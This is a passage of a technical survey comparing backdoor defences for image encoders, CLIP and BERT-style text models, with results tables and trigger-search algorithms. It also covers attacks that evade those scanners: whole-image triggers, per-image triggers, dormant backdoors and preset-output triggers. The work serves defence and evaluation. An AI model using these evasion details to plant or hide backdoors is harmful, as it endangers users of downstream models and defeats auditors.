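SSL-Cleanse also identifies the cluster the trigger leads to, so the defender can look at the pictures in it and guess what the attacker wanted. This is only a small advantage over DECREE, because a defender can stamp DECREE's patch on a few images and find the clean pictures with the closest embeddings in seconds.

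The collapse search seems the better default when the defender doesn't know where the target might be, because its main assumption is that triggered images end up in one place, which follows from how BadEncoder works. Clusters make more sense when the suspected attack is data poisoning aimed at an ordinary category and the defender has images that cover the likely categories.

### Trials by the designers of new attacks

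Later tests of SSL-Cleanse come from researchers proposing attacks, who have an interest in seeing it fail. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran it on a CIFAR-10 encoder they had backdoored with an optimised trigger. SSL-Cleanse gave an anomaly index of 1.56, below the threshold of 2, so it missed the backdoor. Neural Cleanse gave 1.34. The paper reports that its attack also evaded DECREE. The SSL-Cleanse result shows that a carefully built trigger can evade it, but a single index is little evidence of how often that would happen.

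GhostEncoder is an attack that uses a neural network to hide a short message in each picture as faint noise, so the trigger differs from picture to picture. Wang, Yin and colleagues report that their attack withstands SSL-Cleanse, but they tested only its repair step. They supplied the true triggers instead of searching for them, and ran two rounds of repair on encoders trained on CIFAR-10. The "before" figures in the table come from their main results for the same attack.

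| Classifier built on the encoder | Clean accuracy, before repair | Clean accuracy, after repair | Attack success rate, before repair | Attack success rate, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 76.28% | 24.05% | 96.57% | 7.75% |
| GTSRB | 64.92% | 5.90% | 65.19% | 0.00% |
| SVHN | 55.98% | 52.11% | 24.41% | 24.13% |

On STL-10 and GTSRB, the repair removed the backdoor but also ruined the encoder. The attack success rate of zero on GTSRB means little because the classifier got 94% of the clean traffic signs wrong. On SVHN, the repair changed almost nothing, but there was hardly a backdoor to remove, since a clean encoder already assigned 20.98% of the triggered images to the target digit.

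Wang, Yin and colleagues conclude that SSL-Cleanse cannot deal with GhostEncoder. Their repair results support this for two of the three classifiers. But they don't show how the same repair affects clean accuracy on an encoder with an ordinary patch trigger, so the damage could partly come from the way they ran it. They didn't test detection, since they neither clustered embeddings nor searched for a patch. There is still good reason to expect the search to fail, because it looks for one pattern that works on every image, and GhostEncoder has no such pattern.

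### Clustering in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers treat the cluster approach as an established idea but seldom test SSL-Cleanse itself. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) cites SSL-Cleanse as an example of work that builds pseudo-labels by clustering and then reuses detectors made for labelled data. Chen, Gui and colleagues object that precomputed pseudo-labels are hard to obtain in practice. Their detector uses an image generator to rebuild a picture from its embedding, then checks whether the result still shows the same thing.

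They compare it with four other defences, which include another cluster-based method, PatchSearch, but not SSL-Cleanse. PatchSearch, from *Defending Against Patch-Based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023), looks for poisoned images in the training data, so it can't help someone who has only the finished encoder. In a test by Chen and colleagues with 1% of the images poisoned, it found 23.1% of the poisoned images from SSL-Backdoor and 8.7% of those from BadCLIP, an attack on CLIP that uses optimised noise as its trigger. Adding a classifier trained with 10,000 clean images raised detection to 98.3% for SSL-Backdoor but only 17.8% for BadCLIP.

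*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences, including Neural Cleanse and DECREE but not SSL-Cleanse, against a backdoor that stays dormant until a user fine-tunes the encoder.

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) keeps the loop over targets but doesn't need clusters, because it scans CLIP models that a user has already adapted to a fixed set of classes and can run one search per class. Unlike Neural Cleanse, it ranks the classes by how often the recovered trigger works and how low the search's loss gets. It converts both to standard scores across the classes and subtracts the second from the first. It then standardises the results and flags the model if the highest is at least 2. The paper recommends tuning this threshold when the defender has a few models known to be clean or backdoored. That is sensible, since with 100 classes the highest score will often exceed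 2 by chance.

BackdoorIDS, by Huang and colleagues, also uses clustering, but to judge single inputs. It masks parts of an image to produce a sequence of versions, then clusters their embeddings. A clean image should give one cluster, while a triggered image should give more than one because its embedding jumps once the mask covers the trigger. The method sets a clustering radius, so it doesn't have to choose K, but a smaller radius raises more false alarms as well as exposing more triggered images. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) also judges single inputs, but instead of clustering it uses a decoder that tries to rebuild the image from its embedding. Both methods need a triggered image to arrive before they can find anything, whereas SSL-Cleanse and DECREE can examine an encoder before anyone uses it.

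## Image backdoors that the collapse search misses

The collapse search assumes that the trigger covers a small area and that the same pattern works on every input. Feng and colleagues accordingly limit their claims to static triggers, such as patches, that are universal, meaning they work on images of every class except the target.

A trigger can cover the whole picture and still be hard to see. DECREE scores a trigger by how much of the picture it replaces. If an attacker blends a faint pattern into every pixel at 20% strength, even a search that recovers the pattern exactly returns 0.2, twice the cut-off, and the encoder passes as clean. A pattern at 5% strength would score 0.05, so in principle DECREE could flag some whole-image triggers. But DECREE can only try patches that blend each pixel towards a fixed colour. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a white pattern at 5% strength brightens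 a black pixel by 0.05 and leaves a white pixel unchanged. DECREE therefore cannot exactly reproduce a trigger that adds the same small amount to every pixel or bends the picture slightly.

Some triggers, like GhostEncoder's, change from image to image, so the search has no single patch to find. It needs a large patch to force the embeddings together, much as it would on a clean encoder, so the score falls in the clean range.

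### What the 2023 tests already showed

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on three newer attacks. It detected CorruptEncoder, which uses a patch, with a PL1 of about 0.08. It missed SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, which both scored about 0.23. That is within the range of clean scores, so a cut-off high enough to detect these two attacks would also flag many clean encoders.

CTRL, the attack by Li, Pang and colleagues, spreads its trigger over the whole image, and Feng and colleagues treat it as outside the scope of their method. SSL-Backdoor uses a patch, so they explain that miss differently, saying that the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time in their copy, far below the 99% they expect of a backdoor. This is a reasonable explanation for their copy, which barely had a backdoor to find, but a weaker one for the attack in general. Chen and colleagues' own version succeeded 51.2% of the time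 on a 100-class task, where random guessing would give about 1%, and a user would want to know about a backdoor that works that often.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether triggers that break their assumptions work on encoders. They used two triggers from research on ordinary classifiers: WaNet, which warps the whole picture slightly, and Invisible, which adds faint noise that differs from image to image. Each replaced BadEncoder's white square in an attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with "truck" as the target. The attack success rate on STL-10 was 10.23% for WaNet and 10.02% for Invisible, no better than chance, whereas the square works almost every time. They suggest that a classifier's training labels give the attacker a strong signal to tie a subtle trigger to, while self-supervised training offers only matching and non-matching pairs, so the trigger has to be a distinct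 feature by itself.

The test covered two borrowed triggers on one small network, too few to show that triggers violating DECREE's assumptions generally fail and that the assumptions therefore matter little. CTRL was already evidence against this, since it alters the whole image and still works. The copy that Chen and colleagues planted in a CLIP encoder succeeded 63.6% of the time.

Later work showed that Feng and colleagues were right about WaNet but wrong to expect that other subtle triggers would fail too. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported invisible triggers that succeeded 99% of the time on average. DECREE missed all six of the encoders scanned, with scores from 0.15 to 0.39. *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, March 2026) reported triggers that differ from image to image and succeed at least 93% of the time, again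 with every DECREE score above 0.1. Both results come from researchers promoting their own attacks, but they match what we would expect from the design of the search. When Wang, Hasan and colleagues retested WaNet on encoders, it succeeded only 4% to 16% of the time.

### Patches that do not cause a collapse

DECREE can miss a small trigger that works on every image, because it also relies on the triggered embeddings being almost identical. The DRUPE attack uses a patch but keeps the triggered embeddings spread out in much the same way as those of ordinary images.

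*DeDe* reran DECREE on ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and backdoored with BadEncoder or DRUPE, and on a CLIP vision transformer, ViT-B/16, backdoored with the caption-based attack by Carlini and Terzis. DECREE flagged the BadEncoder and CLIP encoders but missed DRUPE. The paper gives only these verdicts, without PL1 scores, and lists DECREE as not applicable to CTRL and BadCLIP because their triggers are not patches. In the same experiments, DRUPE succeeded 96.3% of the time against a classifier trained on clean data. In DECREE's own test of an evasive attacker, evading the scan lowered the attack's success rate by about 30 points. DRUPE seems to avoid most of that loss.

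The attack in *Poison-then-Hide* stays dormant until a user fine-tunes the encoder, so a scan of the downloaded file may find no collapse. Jin and colleagues list DECREE and DeDe among six defences that did not reliably handle it. Scanning again after fine-tuning would address the dormancy, but the search could still miss the trigger because it is a faint change to the whole image.

### Checking each input instead

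A backdoor does nothing until a triggered input reaches the encoder, so a defender can check inputs as they arrive. This can work even when the trigger differs from image to image, because the checker judges each image on its own. However, the defender doesn't find out whether the encoder is backdoored before putting it to use. Repeated alarms would be good evidence of a backdoor, but they would come only after the attack had begun. The checker also has to run on every image for as long as the encoder is in service.

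*TrojanDec* (Liu, Wang and Jia, 2025) checks an image for a trigger by hiding parts of it. For a 32-by-32-pixel image, it covers a 15-by-15 square with random colours and moves the square one pixel at a time, giving 18 × 18 = 324 masked copies. It then computes the cosine similarity between each copy's embedding and that of the uncovered image. The similarities form one group for a clean image but two for a triggered image, because hiding about a quarter of the trigger is enough to break the backdoor. In the paper's example, most copies with the trigger partly hidden score below 0.7, and most of the others score above 0.9.

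The method runs k-means with one group and with two, and compares how tight the groups are with how tight they would be for random numbers. If two groups fit better, it flags the image. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, then fills in the hidden square of the copy that differed most from the original, which probably removes the trigger.

On small encoders backdoored with BadEncoder's patch triggers, TrojanDec missed at most 1.12% of triggered images and flagged at most 1.11% of clean ones. On ImageNet and CLIP encoders, it missed at most 1.16% and flagged at most 3.20%. TrojanDec needs neither clean images nor the encoder's weights, so it also works on encoders available only through a web service. Moving the trigger to a random place in each image raised the miss rate to at most 3.12%.

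But TrojanDec still assumes the trigger is a patch. A 15-by-15 square covers 22% of a 32-by-32 image wherever it is placed, so it would hide about the same share of a whole-image trigger in every masked copy. The similarities would then probably not split into two groups.

### Rebuilding the image from its embedding

DeDe and DEFUSE make no assumption about the trigger's size or shape. They rely on the fact that every such backdoor must give an image an embedding that belongs to something else. If a photograph of a cat has the embedding of an airplane, a program that turns embeddings back into pictures should not produce the cat.

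DeDe trains such a program, a decoder, for each suspect encoder:

1. The defender collects unlabelled images, which can come from a public dataset. The encoder stays fixed and computes an embedding for each one.
2. An embedding drops most of the detail in a picture, so the decoder gets some help. DeDe hides 90% of the image and passes the remaining tenth to the decoder along with the embedding.
3. The decoder tries to rebuild the whole image, and training reduces the squared difference between its pixels and the real ones.
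4. To test a new image, DeDe hides 99% of it, so the decoder has to rely mainly on the embedding.
5. If the error is more than 1.5 times the average training error, DeDe flags the image.

With 50,000 training images, the decoder took about 71 minutes to train on one graphics card. In a test set of 10,000 images, half of them with triggers, DeDe caught 93.1% of BadEncoder's triggered images and flagged 6.9% of the clean ones. For CTRL the figures were 87.2% and 12.8%, and for DRUPE 97.6% and 2.4%. For each attack, the rate of missed triggers equals the rate of false alarms. This suggests that DeDe chose the threshold using the correct labels rather than the 1.5 rule, which would be unlikely to give equal rates every time. DeDe also changed the training for CTRL, hiding only 75% of each image and adding embeddings of random noise. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would not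 know to make these changes.

False alarms matter more when triggers are rare. When 1% of the 10,000 images had BadEncoder triggers, DeDe caught 92% of those images and flagged 8.3% of the clean ones. That is 92 correct alarms and about 820 false ones, so about nine in ten alarms were wrong.

DEFUSE, from August 2026, replaces the custom decoder with a ready-made image generator, Stable Diffusion XL. The generator normally starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. Chen and colleagues replace the prompt with the embedding, which a small added layer converts into four vectors. They fine-tune this layer together with most of the parts of the generator that process the prompt. Their training images come from 900 ImageNet classes and contain no triggers.

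To check an image, the defender embeds it with the suspect encoder, generates a new picture from the embedding in 30 steps, and measures the cosine similarity between the two pictures' DINOv2 embeddings. DINOv2 is a separate image encoder that the defender has to trust. Comparing pixels doesn't work well, because two good pictures of the same dog can differ at almost every pixel. On BadEncoder, pixel distance gave an AUROC of 0.689 and DINOv2 gave 0.931. In the CLIP tests, the attacker's target is "banana", so a triggered photograph of anything else tends to produce a banana or a meaningless image, which lowers the similarity.

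Chen and colleagues also reran DeDe and DECREE on 224-by-224-pixel images, mostly with a 50-by-50 trigger. They measured AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5 here because about half of the test images seem to carry a trigger.

| Attack | DeDe, its own trial (AUROC) | DeDe, rerun (AUPRC) | DECREE, rerun (AUPRC) | DEFUSE (AUPRC) |
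|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.981 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | 0.997 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| CTRL | 0.912 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| SSL-Backdoor | not tested | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Optimised trigger of Sun, Zhang and colleagues | not tested | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Caption attack of Carlini and Terzis | 1.000 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| BadCLIP | 0.925 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

DEFUSE scores highest in every row of the rerun, but its designers ran the comparison. On BadEncoder it has 93.4% recall and 84.3% precision, so it would flag about 17 of every 100 clean images.

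The drop in DeDe's scores is hard to explain. Chen and colleagues attribute it to resolution, saying the original tests used 64-by-64-pixel images. But the *DeDe* paper reports perfect separation for the caption attack in its CLIP tests, which used 224-by-224 images. Some of those images may have been small pictures enlarged to fit, which would be easier to rebuild. Chen and colleagues also make a criticism that seems stronger, which is that the uncovered part of the image helps the decoder so much that it can ignore a wrong embedding. When they shrank the trigger to 4 by 4 pixels on small traffic-sign images, DeDe's AUROC fell to 0.824 while the attack still succeeded 96% of the time.

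The DECREE column is weak evidence of how well DECREE detects backdoored encoders, because DECREE gives one verdict per encoder and Chen and colleagues do not explain how they turned it into a detector for single images. Its score on BadEncoder is no better than guessing, although it detected that attack almost perfectly in 2023. The encoder was a ResNet-18 on which the attack succeeded 84.1% of the time, so it would not have qualified for the 2023 trial, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a low score. The *DeDe* rerun also converted DECREE into a single-image detector, by measuring how much each image differs from the recovered patch in the patch's area. The AUROCs were between 0.34 and 0.37, worse than guessing, even for the two encoders that DECREE had correctly flagged.

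Neither DeDe nor DEFUSE was tested on the invisible triggers of 2024 or the image-specific ones of 2026. The closest attacks tested are CTRL and BadCLIP, whose triggers are also hard to see. Rebuilding the image should also work on the newer attacks, because they still have to move the embedding, but this is still a prediction.

DEFUSE also performed poorly against some attacks when triggers were rare. Chen and colleagues put triggers on 1% of the images and let each method discard at most 10%. In the caption attack, DEFUSE found 92.6% of the triggered images, and the attack success rate fell from 95.2% to zero. It found 73.4% of the triggered images in BadCLIP, where the success rate fell only from 88.9% to 73.1%. In BadEncoder it found 39.4%, which did not weaken the attack. When Chen and colleagues added the classifier they had also given PatchSearch, DEFUSE found at least 99.8% of the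 triggered images in all four attacks tested, and success rates fell to 0.1% or less. However, the classifier requires the kind of clean data that DEFUSE was meant to do without.

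## Searching for triggers made of discrete tokens

DECREE finds a patch by making many tiny adjustments to pixels, but text tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted this way. Researchers have got round this by swapping whole tokens, by optimising a blend of tokens and then pushing it towards a single token, or by allowing triggers that don't consist of real tokens. They built the scanners and attacks in this section for models with class labels or fixed target responses, so none of them is label-free as it stands. But *Universal Adversarial Triggers* and similar methods keep the search separate from the loss, so in principle a defender could use a loss based on DECREE's average similarity instead.

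### Why a pixel search does not carry over

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. BERT, a widely used text encoder from Google, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. A token's number is only a row index into a table, and each row holds a vector of 768 numbers. The rest of the model works on these vectors.

In BERT's embedding table, token 2,126 is the word "way", but token 2,127 need not be similar, and there is no token between them. A scanner can use a gradient to estimate how a small change to a token's vector would affect the loss, but the changed vector would no longer match any row of the table. In *PICCOLO*, a scanner for text classifiers, Liu, Shen and colleagues identify looking up tokens in this table as the step that stops gradients from reaching the input.

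Trying every trigger isn't practical either. A vocabulary of V tokens gives V^k sequences of k tokens, which is 27 trillion for V = 30,000 and k = 3. A scanner that tested a million sequences a second would need about ten months, and each test means running the model on a whole batch of texts. Some newer models have vocabularies of about 150,000 tokens, which gives more than 3 quadrillion triples.

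The defender also doesn't know the trigger's length k. An image search can start with a large patch and shrink it gradually, but Liu and colleagues point out that there is no easy way to shorten a token sequence in small steps. Starting with a long sequence doesn't help, because a long enough string of words can make even a clean model assign almost any text to a chosen class.

### Swapping one token for another

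The gradient can't produce a new token, but it can suggest which existing token to try next. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used this idea to fool news classifiers by changing single characters. They represent each character as a list of zeros with a 1 at its place in the alphabet, so replacing character a with character b moves the 1. The estimated change in the loss J is

∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

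One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every replacement at every position, whereas testing the replacements directly would take one forward pass for each. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in an article about Soweto made the classifier switch from "World" to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, extended the method to find one short string that works on any input. Their search runs as follows:

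1. Choose a length and fill the trigger with a dummy word, such as "the the the".
2. Put the trigger in front of a batch of texts. Compute the average loss towards the target label, and the gradient gᵢ of that loss with respect to each trigger token's vector eᵢ.
3. At each position, score every token in the vocabulary by (e′ − eᵢ) · gᵢ, where e′ is the candidate's vector. Keep the few candidates with the lowest scores.
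4. Run the model on those candidates, keep the combinations with the lowest actual loss, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose, for example, that token vectors had only two numbers. The current token is at (0.2, 0.1) and the gradient is (1, −2). A candidate at (0.1, 0.4) scores −0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = −0.7, so the loss should fall. A candidate at (0.5, 0.2) scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.1, so the loss should rise slightly. For BERT, scoring the whole vocabulary takes about 23 million multiplications, much less computation than running the model.

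The score assumes that the loss changes linearly between the old vector and the new one. This is a good approximation for a small step, but swapping a token is usually a large one. Step 4 catches bad suggestions by measuring the real loss, but it can't recover a good token that the estimate ranked too low. The search can also get stuck on a string that no single swap improves, even if changing two tokens together would.

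The search always returns real tokens, but rarely a sequence that a person would write. Wallace and colleagues found that adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, although the classifier had no planted backdoor. A single word cut accuracy to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%. So a working string is evidence of a backdoor only if it is shorter or more effective than the strings the same search finds in a clean model.

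### Sharpening a probability distribution

Another approach turns the choice of a token into a blend of all tokens, which the scanner can adjust smoothly. Each trigger position i gets one adjustable score wᵢⱼ for every token j in the vocabulary, and the model receives a weighted average of all the token vectors:

vᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ eⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = exp(wᵢⱼ/λ) / Σₖ exp(wᵢₖ/λ)

The weights α are positive and add up to 1. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the blend is a real token. Ordinary gradient descent can update the scores w.

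Without further constraints, the search tends to settle on a blend of many tokens, which can't be typed as text. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* that a model sees only real token vectors in training, so its behaviour between them is largely undefined. When they optimised blends directly, the loss became extremely small for both a backdoored and a clean sentiment model, so a scanner that relied on this loss would raise many false alarms.

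Dynamic bound-scaling (DBS) gradually forces the blend of tokens towards a single token by lowering the temperature λ. For example, if three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at λ = 2, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at λ = 1. At λ = 0.25, the first token has 98% of the weight. Starting at a very low temperature doesn't work because the loss then has many steep peaks, and the search gets stuck on real tokens that don't activate the backdoor.

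DBS checks the loss at regular intervals. If the loss is below a set bound, DBS halves the temperature. If not, it multiplies the temperature by 5, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores to help the search escape a poor solution. This relies on the planted trigger having a very small loss at every temperature, because the attacker trained the model that way. A solution with a large loss therefore can't be the trigger, which isn't something most optimisation problems guarantee about their solutions. DBS saves a result only when every position has settled on one token and the loss is still below the bound. It runs the search for each possible target label and flags the model if the lowest loss is under a threshold.

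Shen and colleagues tested DBS on models from TrojAI, a backdoor-scanning contest organised by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. On the contest's test models, DBS detected backdoors with 95.4% accuracy in models for sentiment analysis, 91.6% for recognising names and 90.5% for question answering. The token-swapping search of Wallace and colleagues scored 85.4%, 89.7% and 78.3% on the same models. However, Shen and colleagues set the threshold for DBS using a quarter of the contest's training models, labelled as backdoored or clean, and someone scanning a single downloaded model has no such collection.

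PICCOLO also optimises weights, but over whole words. In one example, the backdoor's trigger is "immensity", which BERT's tokeniser splits into "im", "men" and "sity". GBDA, an earlier method that searches for each token separately, returned "im", "van" and "duty". That combination succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 100% for the real trigger. PICCOLO uses a list of about 7,000 common words, each linked to its tokens, so the pieces of a word always change together. The weight of each word is x = (tanh(z) + 1)/2, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and the optimiser updates z. The weights must add up to 1, but PICCOLO rescales them only once every 30 rounds, because rescaling every round held back the real trigger words.

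Liu and colleagues' method, PICCOLO, tests the most heavily weighted words alone and in pairs, without trying to recover the exact trigger. If any word or pair succeeds more than 90% of the time, it flags the model. Otherwise it checks whether the classifier relies on the same directions in the embedding that reveal the presence of one of those words. This check catches some long triggers that the search finds only in part. In one backdoored model, no single word or pair from the seven-word trigger worked, but PICCOLO ranked the trigger word "belief" highly, and the check gave a score of 193, above its cut-off of 170. A clean model's highest score was 119.

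In a set of 12 backdoored models of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, at least one true trigger word was among the top ten in 10 cases. Overall accuracy was around 90%. When attackers used words outside PICCOLO's word list, it detected only 58% of the backdoored models, and doubling the list to 14,000 words raised this to 83%. The second check also needs a classifier, which an encoder doesn't have. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) reports that PICCOLO's search barely converged on backdoored encoders whose triggers have no label attached.

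### Optimising free vectors

The easiest search drops the requirement that the trigger consist of tokens. The scanner inserts one or more free vectors v among the text's token vectors and updates them by gradient descent:

v ← v − η ∇L(v)

where η is the step size. This is a soft trigger, and it makes the search as smooth as a search over pixels. Scanners for BERT-style encoders and for CLIP's text encoder use soft triggers for this reason.

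Soft triggers can take far more values than hard ones. One BERT token can take about 30,000 values, or roughly 2¹⁵. One free vector has 768 numbers, and at 32 bits each there are 2^24,576 possible vectors. Nearly all of them are far from anything that occurred in training. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), a study of optimised prompts, cites earlier work that found soft prompts to be out of distribution compared with real token vectors.

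A defender who wants readable words can replace each vector with the nearest token vector in the table, which *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) defines as projecting a continuous prompt to a discrete one. The resulting words often lose the vectors' effect. In the "immensity" model, Liu and colleagues found a free vector that flipped all 20 test sentences, but the nearest word, "lankan", flipped only a quarter of them.

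The difference in difficulty also appears outside backdoor scanning. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) searches for a 20-token suffix that pushes a language model's internal activations towards a target that makes it write in German. When 20 free vectors replaced the tokens, the suffix worked on 96.7% of prompts for Gemma-2-2B and 93.3% for Qwen3-1.7B at the lower of two target strengths. The discrete version did worse, so the paper concludes that the search over tokens is a limitation. At the higher strength, Qwen's rate with free vectors fell to 70% because the model often produced nothing. The vectors had probably pushed it too far from normal input.

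| Search | What the optimiser updates | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Token swaps | Real tokens, one position at a time | A string of real tokens, often nonsense |
| DBS | Weights over all tokens, with a falling temperature | A string of real tokens, if the weights settle on one token per position |
| PICCOLO | Weights over about 7,000 words | A list of likely trigger words to test |
| Soft trigger | Free vectors | Evidence that some vector works, with no guarantee that any text does |

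Even a string of real tokens may change when written out as text, because the tokeniser may split the text differently. A scanner should therefore convert its result to text and test it again.

### Do the searches recover the real trigger?

A scanner can flag a backdoored model correctly without finding the trigger the attacker planted. In two papers, a team at Penn State University measured how well two methods recover the trigger itself from language models that act as classifiers. Both methods need the list of possible responses and clean labelled examples for each response.

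*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, September 2025) builds the trigger one token at a time. It scores every token by how strongly the token pushes clean inputs towards the target response and keeps the best 20. It then combines those 20 with every other token in every order, keeps the best 20 pairs, and does the same for triples. The search is feasible because it tests millions of candidates instead of trillions, but it works only if part of the trigger has an effect by itself.

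Words typical of the target class can be mistaken for triggers. If the target class is "positive", for example, "magnificent" moves the model towards it even without a backdoor. The method therefore first excludes tokens that the original model strongly associates with either class, then penalizes candidates whose internal activations resemble those of ordinary examples from the target class.

The trial used ten copies of FLAN-T5-small, a Google language model, fine-tuned to judge film reviews. Five were clean, and five had a backdoor that made them label negative reviews as positive at least 98% of the time when the trigger "Tell me seriously" was present. The word "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored models. The paper shows the final three-word rankings for two of the models, and the full trigger ranked second in one and first in the other. The result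 is promising, but the sample was small, and the trial tested only one trigger and did not compare the method with others.

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) changes the penalty to measure whether a candidate shifts the model's internal activations in the direction from other classes to the target class. In one backdoored FLAN-T5-small, "seriously" ranked 830th when the score ignored this direction, behind words such as "Effective" and "adept", and second with the new penalty.

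The team tested four models, from FLAN-T5-small to Qwen3-4B, on classifying sentiment and question topics. The trigger was either "Tell me seriously" or the single token "mb". In a clean-label attack, the trigger appears only in training texts that already belong to the target class. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds it to texts from other classes and mislabels them. The table shows how many trigger tokens each method recovered from ten backdoored copies of Qwen3-4B trained to sort questions into seven topics.

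| Method | "Tell me seriously", clean-label (of 30 tokens) | "Tell me seriously", dirty-label (of 30) | "mb", clean-label (of 10) | "mb", dirty-label (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CSO-LLM*, discrete search | 25 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Same search without the penalty | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Token swaps (Wallace and colleagues) | 8 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| DBS (Shen and colleagues) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| PICCOLO (Liu and colleagues) | 2 | 1 | not in its word list | not in its word list |

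Across all the models and tasks, the new method found 22 to 30 of the 30 tokens. Token swapping, the best of the older methods, never found more than 14, and GBDA found none. These figures count tokens, not whole triggers, so a score of 25 means that the search recovered the complete phrase in five to eight of the ten models.

The older methods probably look worse here than they are. PICCOLO was not meant to recover exact triggers, and DBS relied on a threshold learned from models known to be clean or backdoored, which the Penn State team did not allow. The team also ran the rival methods itself, on generative models that DBS and PICCOLO were not designed for. The search without the penalty has the same four scores (5, 8, 10 and 10) in three set-ups, which may be a copying error. None of this explains the gap on the three-word trigger, which appears on every model tested.

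The search took 1,400 minutes (about 23 hours) to scan a single Qwen3-0.6B sentiment model on one graphics card, compared with 8 minutes for DBS. An attacker can also choose a trigger that the penalty suppresses. The method missed all ten models backdoored with "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger for "positive". This attack was less precise, though, because other positive words, such as "excellent", had a median success rate of 42% on these models, against 13% on models with the ordinary trigger. A user would therefore be more likely to notice something odd.

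### Ease of search against realism

Every real token is also a vector, so if no soft trigger produces the effect, no hard trigger of the same length and position can produce it either. Gradient descent may miss the best vector, but a thorough soft search that finds nothing is still useful evidence that a model is clean. Finding a soft trigger is much weaker evidence that a model is backdoored, because a clean model may also respond to some vector that no text can produce.

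If a hard search succeeds, the defender has a string to type in and test, although that string may be a weakness nobody planted, as "zoning tapping fiennes" shows. If it fails, it may simply have stalled before finding the trigger. Russinovich reported in *What the Model Cannot See* (October 2026) that greedy token searches never recovered the triggers of backdoored language models because the objective was largely flat away from them. Scoring a list of 192 candidates, however, ranked the true trigger first every time.

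A defender who wants to filter the trigger out of incoming text needs its actual words, but one who only wants to decide whether to use a model needs just a verdict, and for that the faster soft search can come close to the discrete one. On the Qwen3-4B topic models, the soft version of *CSO-LLM* caught 35 of 40 backdoored models and flagged 2 of 10 clean ones, while the discrete version caught 38 and flagged 1. On the smaller Qwen model used for timing, the soft search took 20 minutes, one-seventieth of the time the discrete search took. However, the soft search used the class-based penalty to avoid vectors that merely imitate the target class, and a defender with only an encoder has no classes from which to build that penalty.

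## LMSanitator: recovering the attacker's output vector in BERT-style models

LMSanitator (Wei et al., 2023) uses soft triggers to scan BERT-style encoders for backdoors in which a trigger word makes the encoder return the same vector for every text. It does not need a list of classes. It recovers that vector, the attacker's target embedding, without identifying the trigger word, which avoids a search through discrete tokens.

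### Triggers with a preset output

BERT returns one vector for every token in a text. It also adds a classification token at the start, and developers usually feed that token's vector to a classifier. They then fine-tune the whole model on labelled examples of their task.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, planted backdoors that need no knowledge of that task. Their attack, NeuBA, continues BERT's ordinary training with one extra loss. When a text x contains the trigger t, the classification token's vector must equal a preset vector v:

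f(x ⊕ t) ≈ v for every text x

The classifier g takes only this vector as input, so it gives every triggered text the same label, g(v). The attacker can't know in advance which label that will be, but can find out by sending the trigger to the finished system. After fine-tuning for sentiment, toxic language or spam classification, NeuBA's success rates on BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related model, ranged from 91.9% to 100%. These are the best results for each label over several fine-tuning runs, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

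A single trigger might lead to a label the attacker doesn't want, so these attacks plant several, each with its own vector. The POR attack (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021, *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*) chooses the vectors to spread over the possible labels. A linear classifier computes its scores as W·v + b. Replacing v with −v flips the sign of W·v but leaves b unchanged, so in a two-class task opposite vectors tend to get opposite labels. For tasks with more classes, POR splits the vector into three blocks and fills each with either 1s or −1s, which gives 2³ = 8 vectors. Eight triggers built this way reached 95% of the labels on average in a news task with four topics, and 67.8% in a task with nine classes.

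Some users classify text by having the model fill in a blank, as in "It was a ___ movie". *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen et al., 2022) adapted the attack to this case. Its attack, BToP, makes the model output the preset vector at the blank whenever the text contains a trigger, which is a rare token such as "cf" or "mn". Across six tasks on RoBERTa-large, 99.5% of correct predictions could be changed by at least one of the six triggers.

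Fine-tuning on enough data removes these backdoors. POR stopped working after fine-tuning on 512,000 examples, though most public classification datasets are much smaller. Wei and colleagues worry more about prompt-tuning, in which the user freezes the downloaded model and trains only a small set of extra vectors. The backdoor stays intact because the model's weights don't change, and one frozen model is often used for many tasks.

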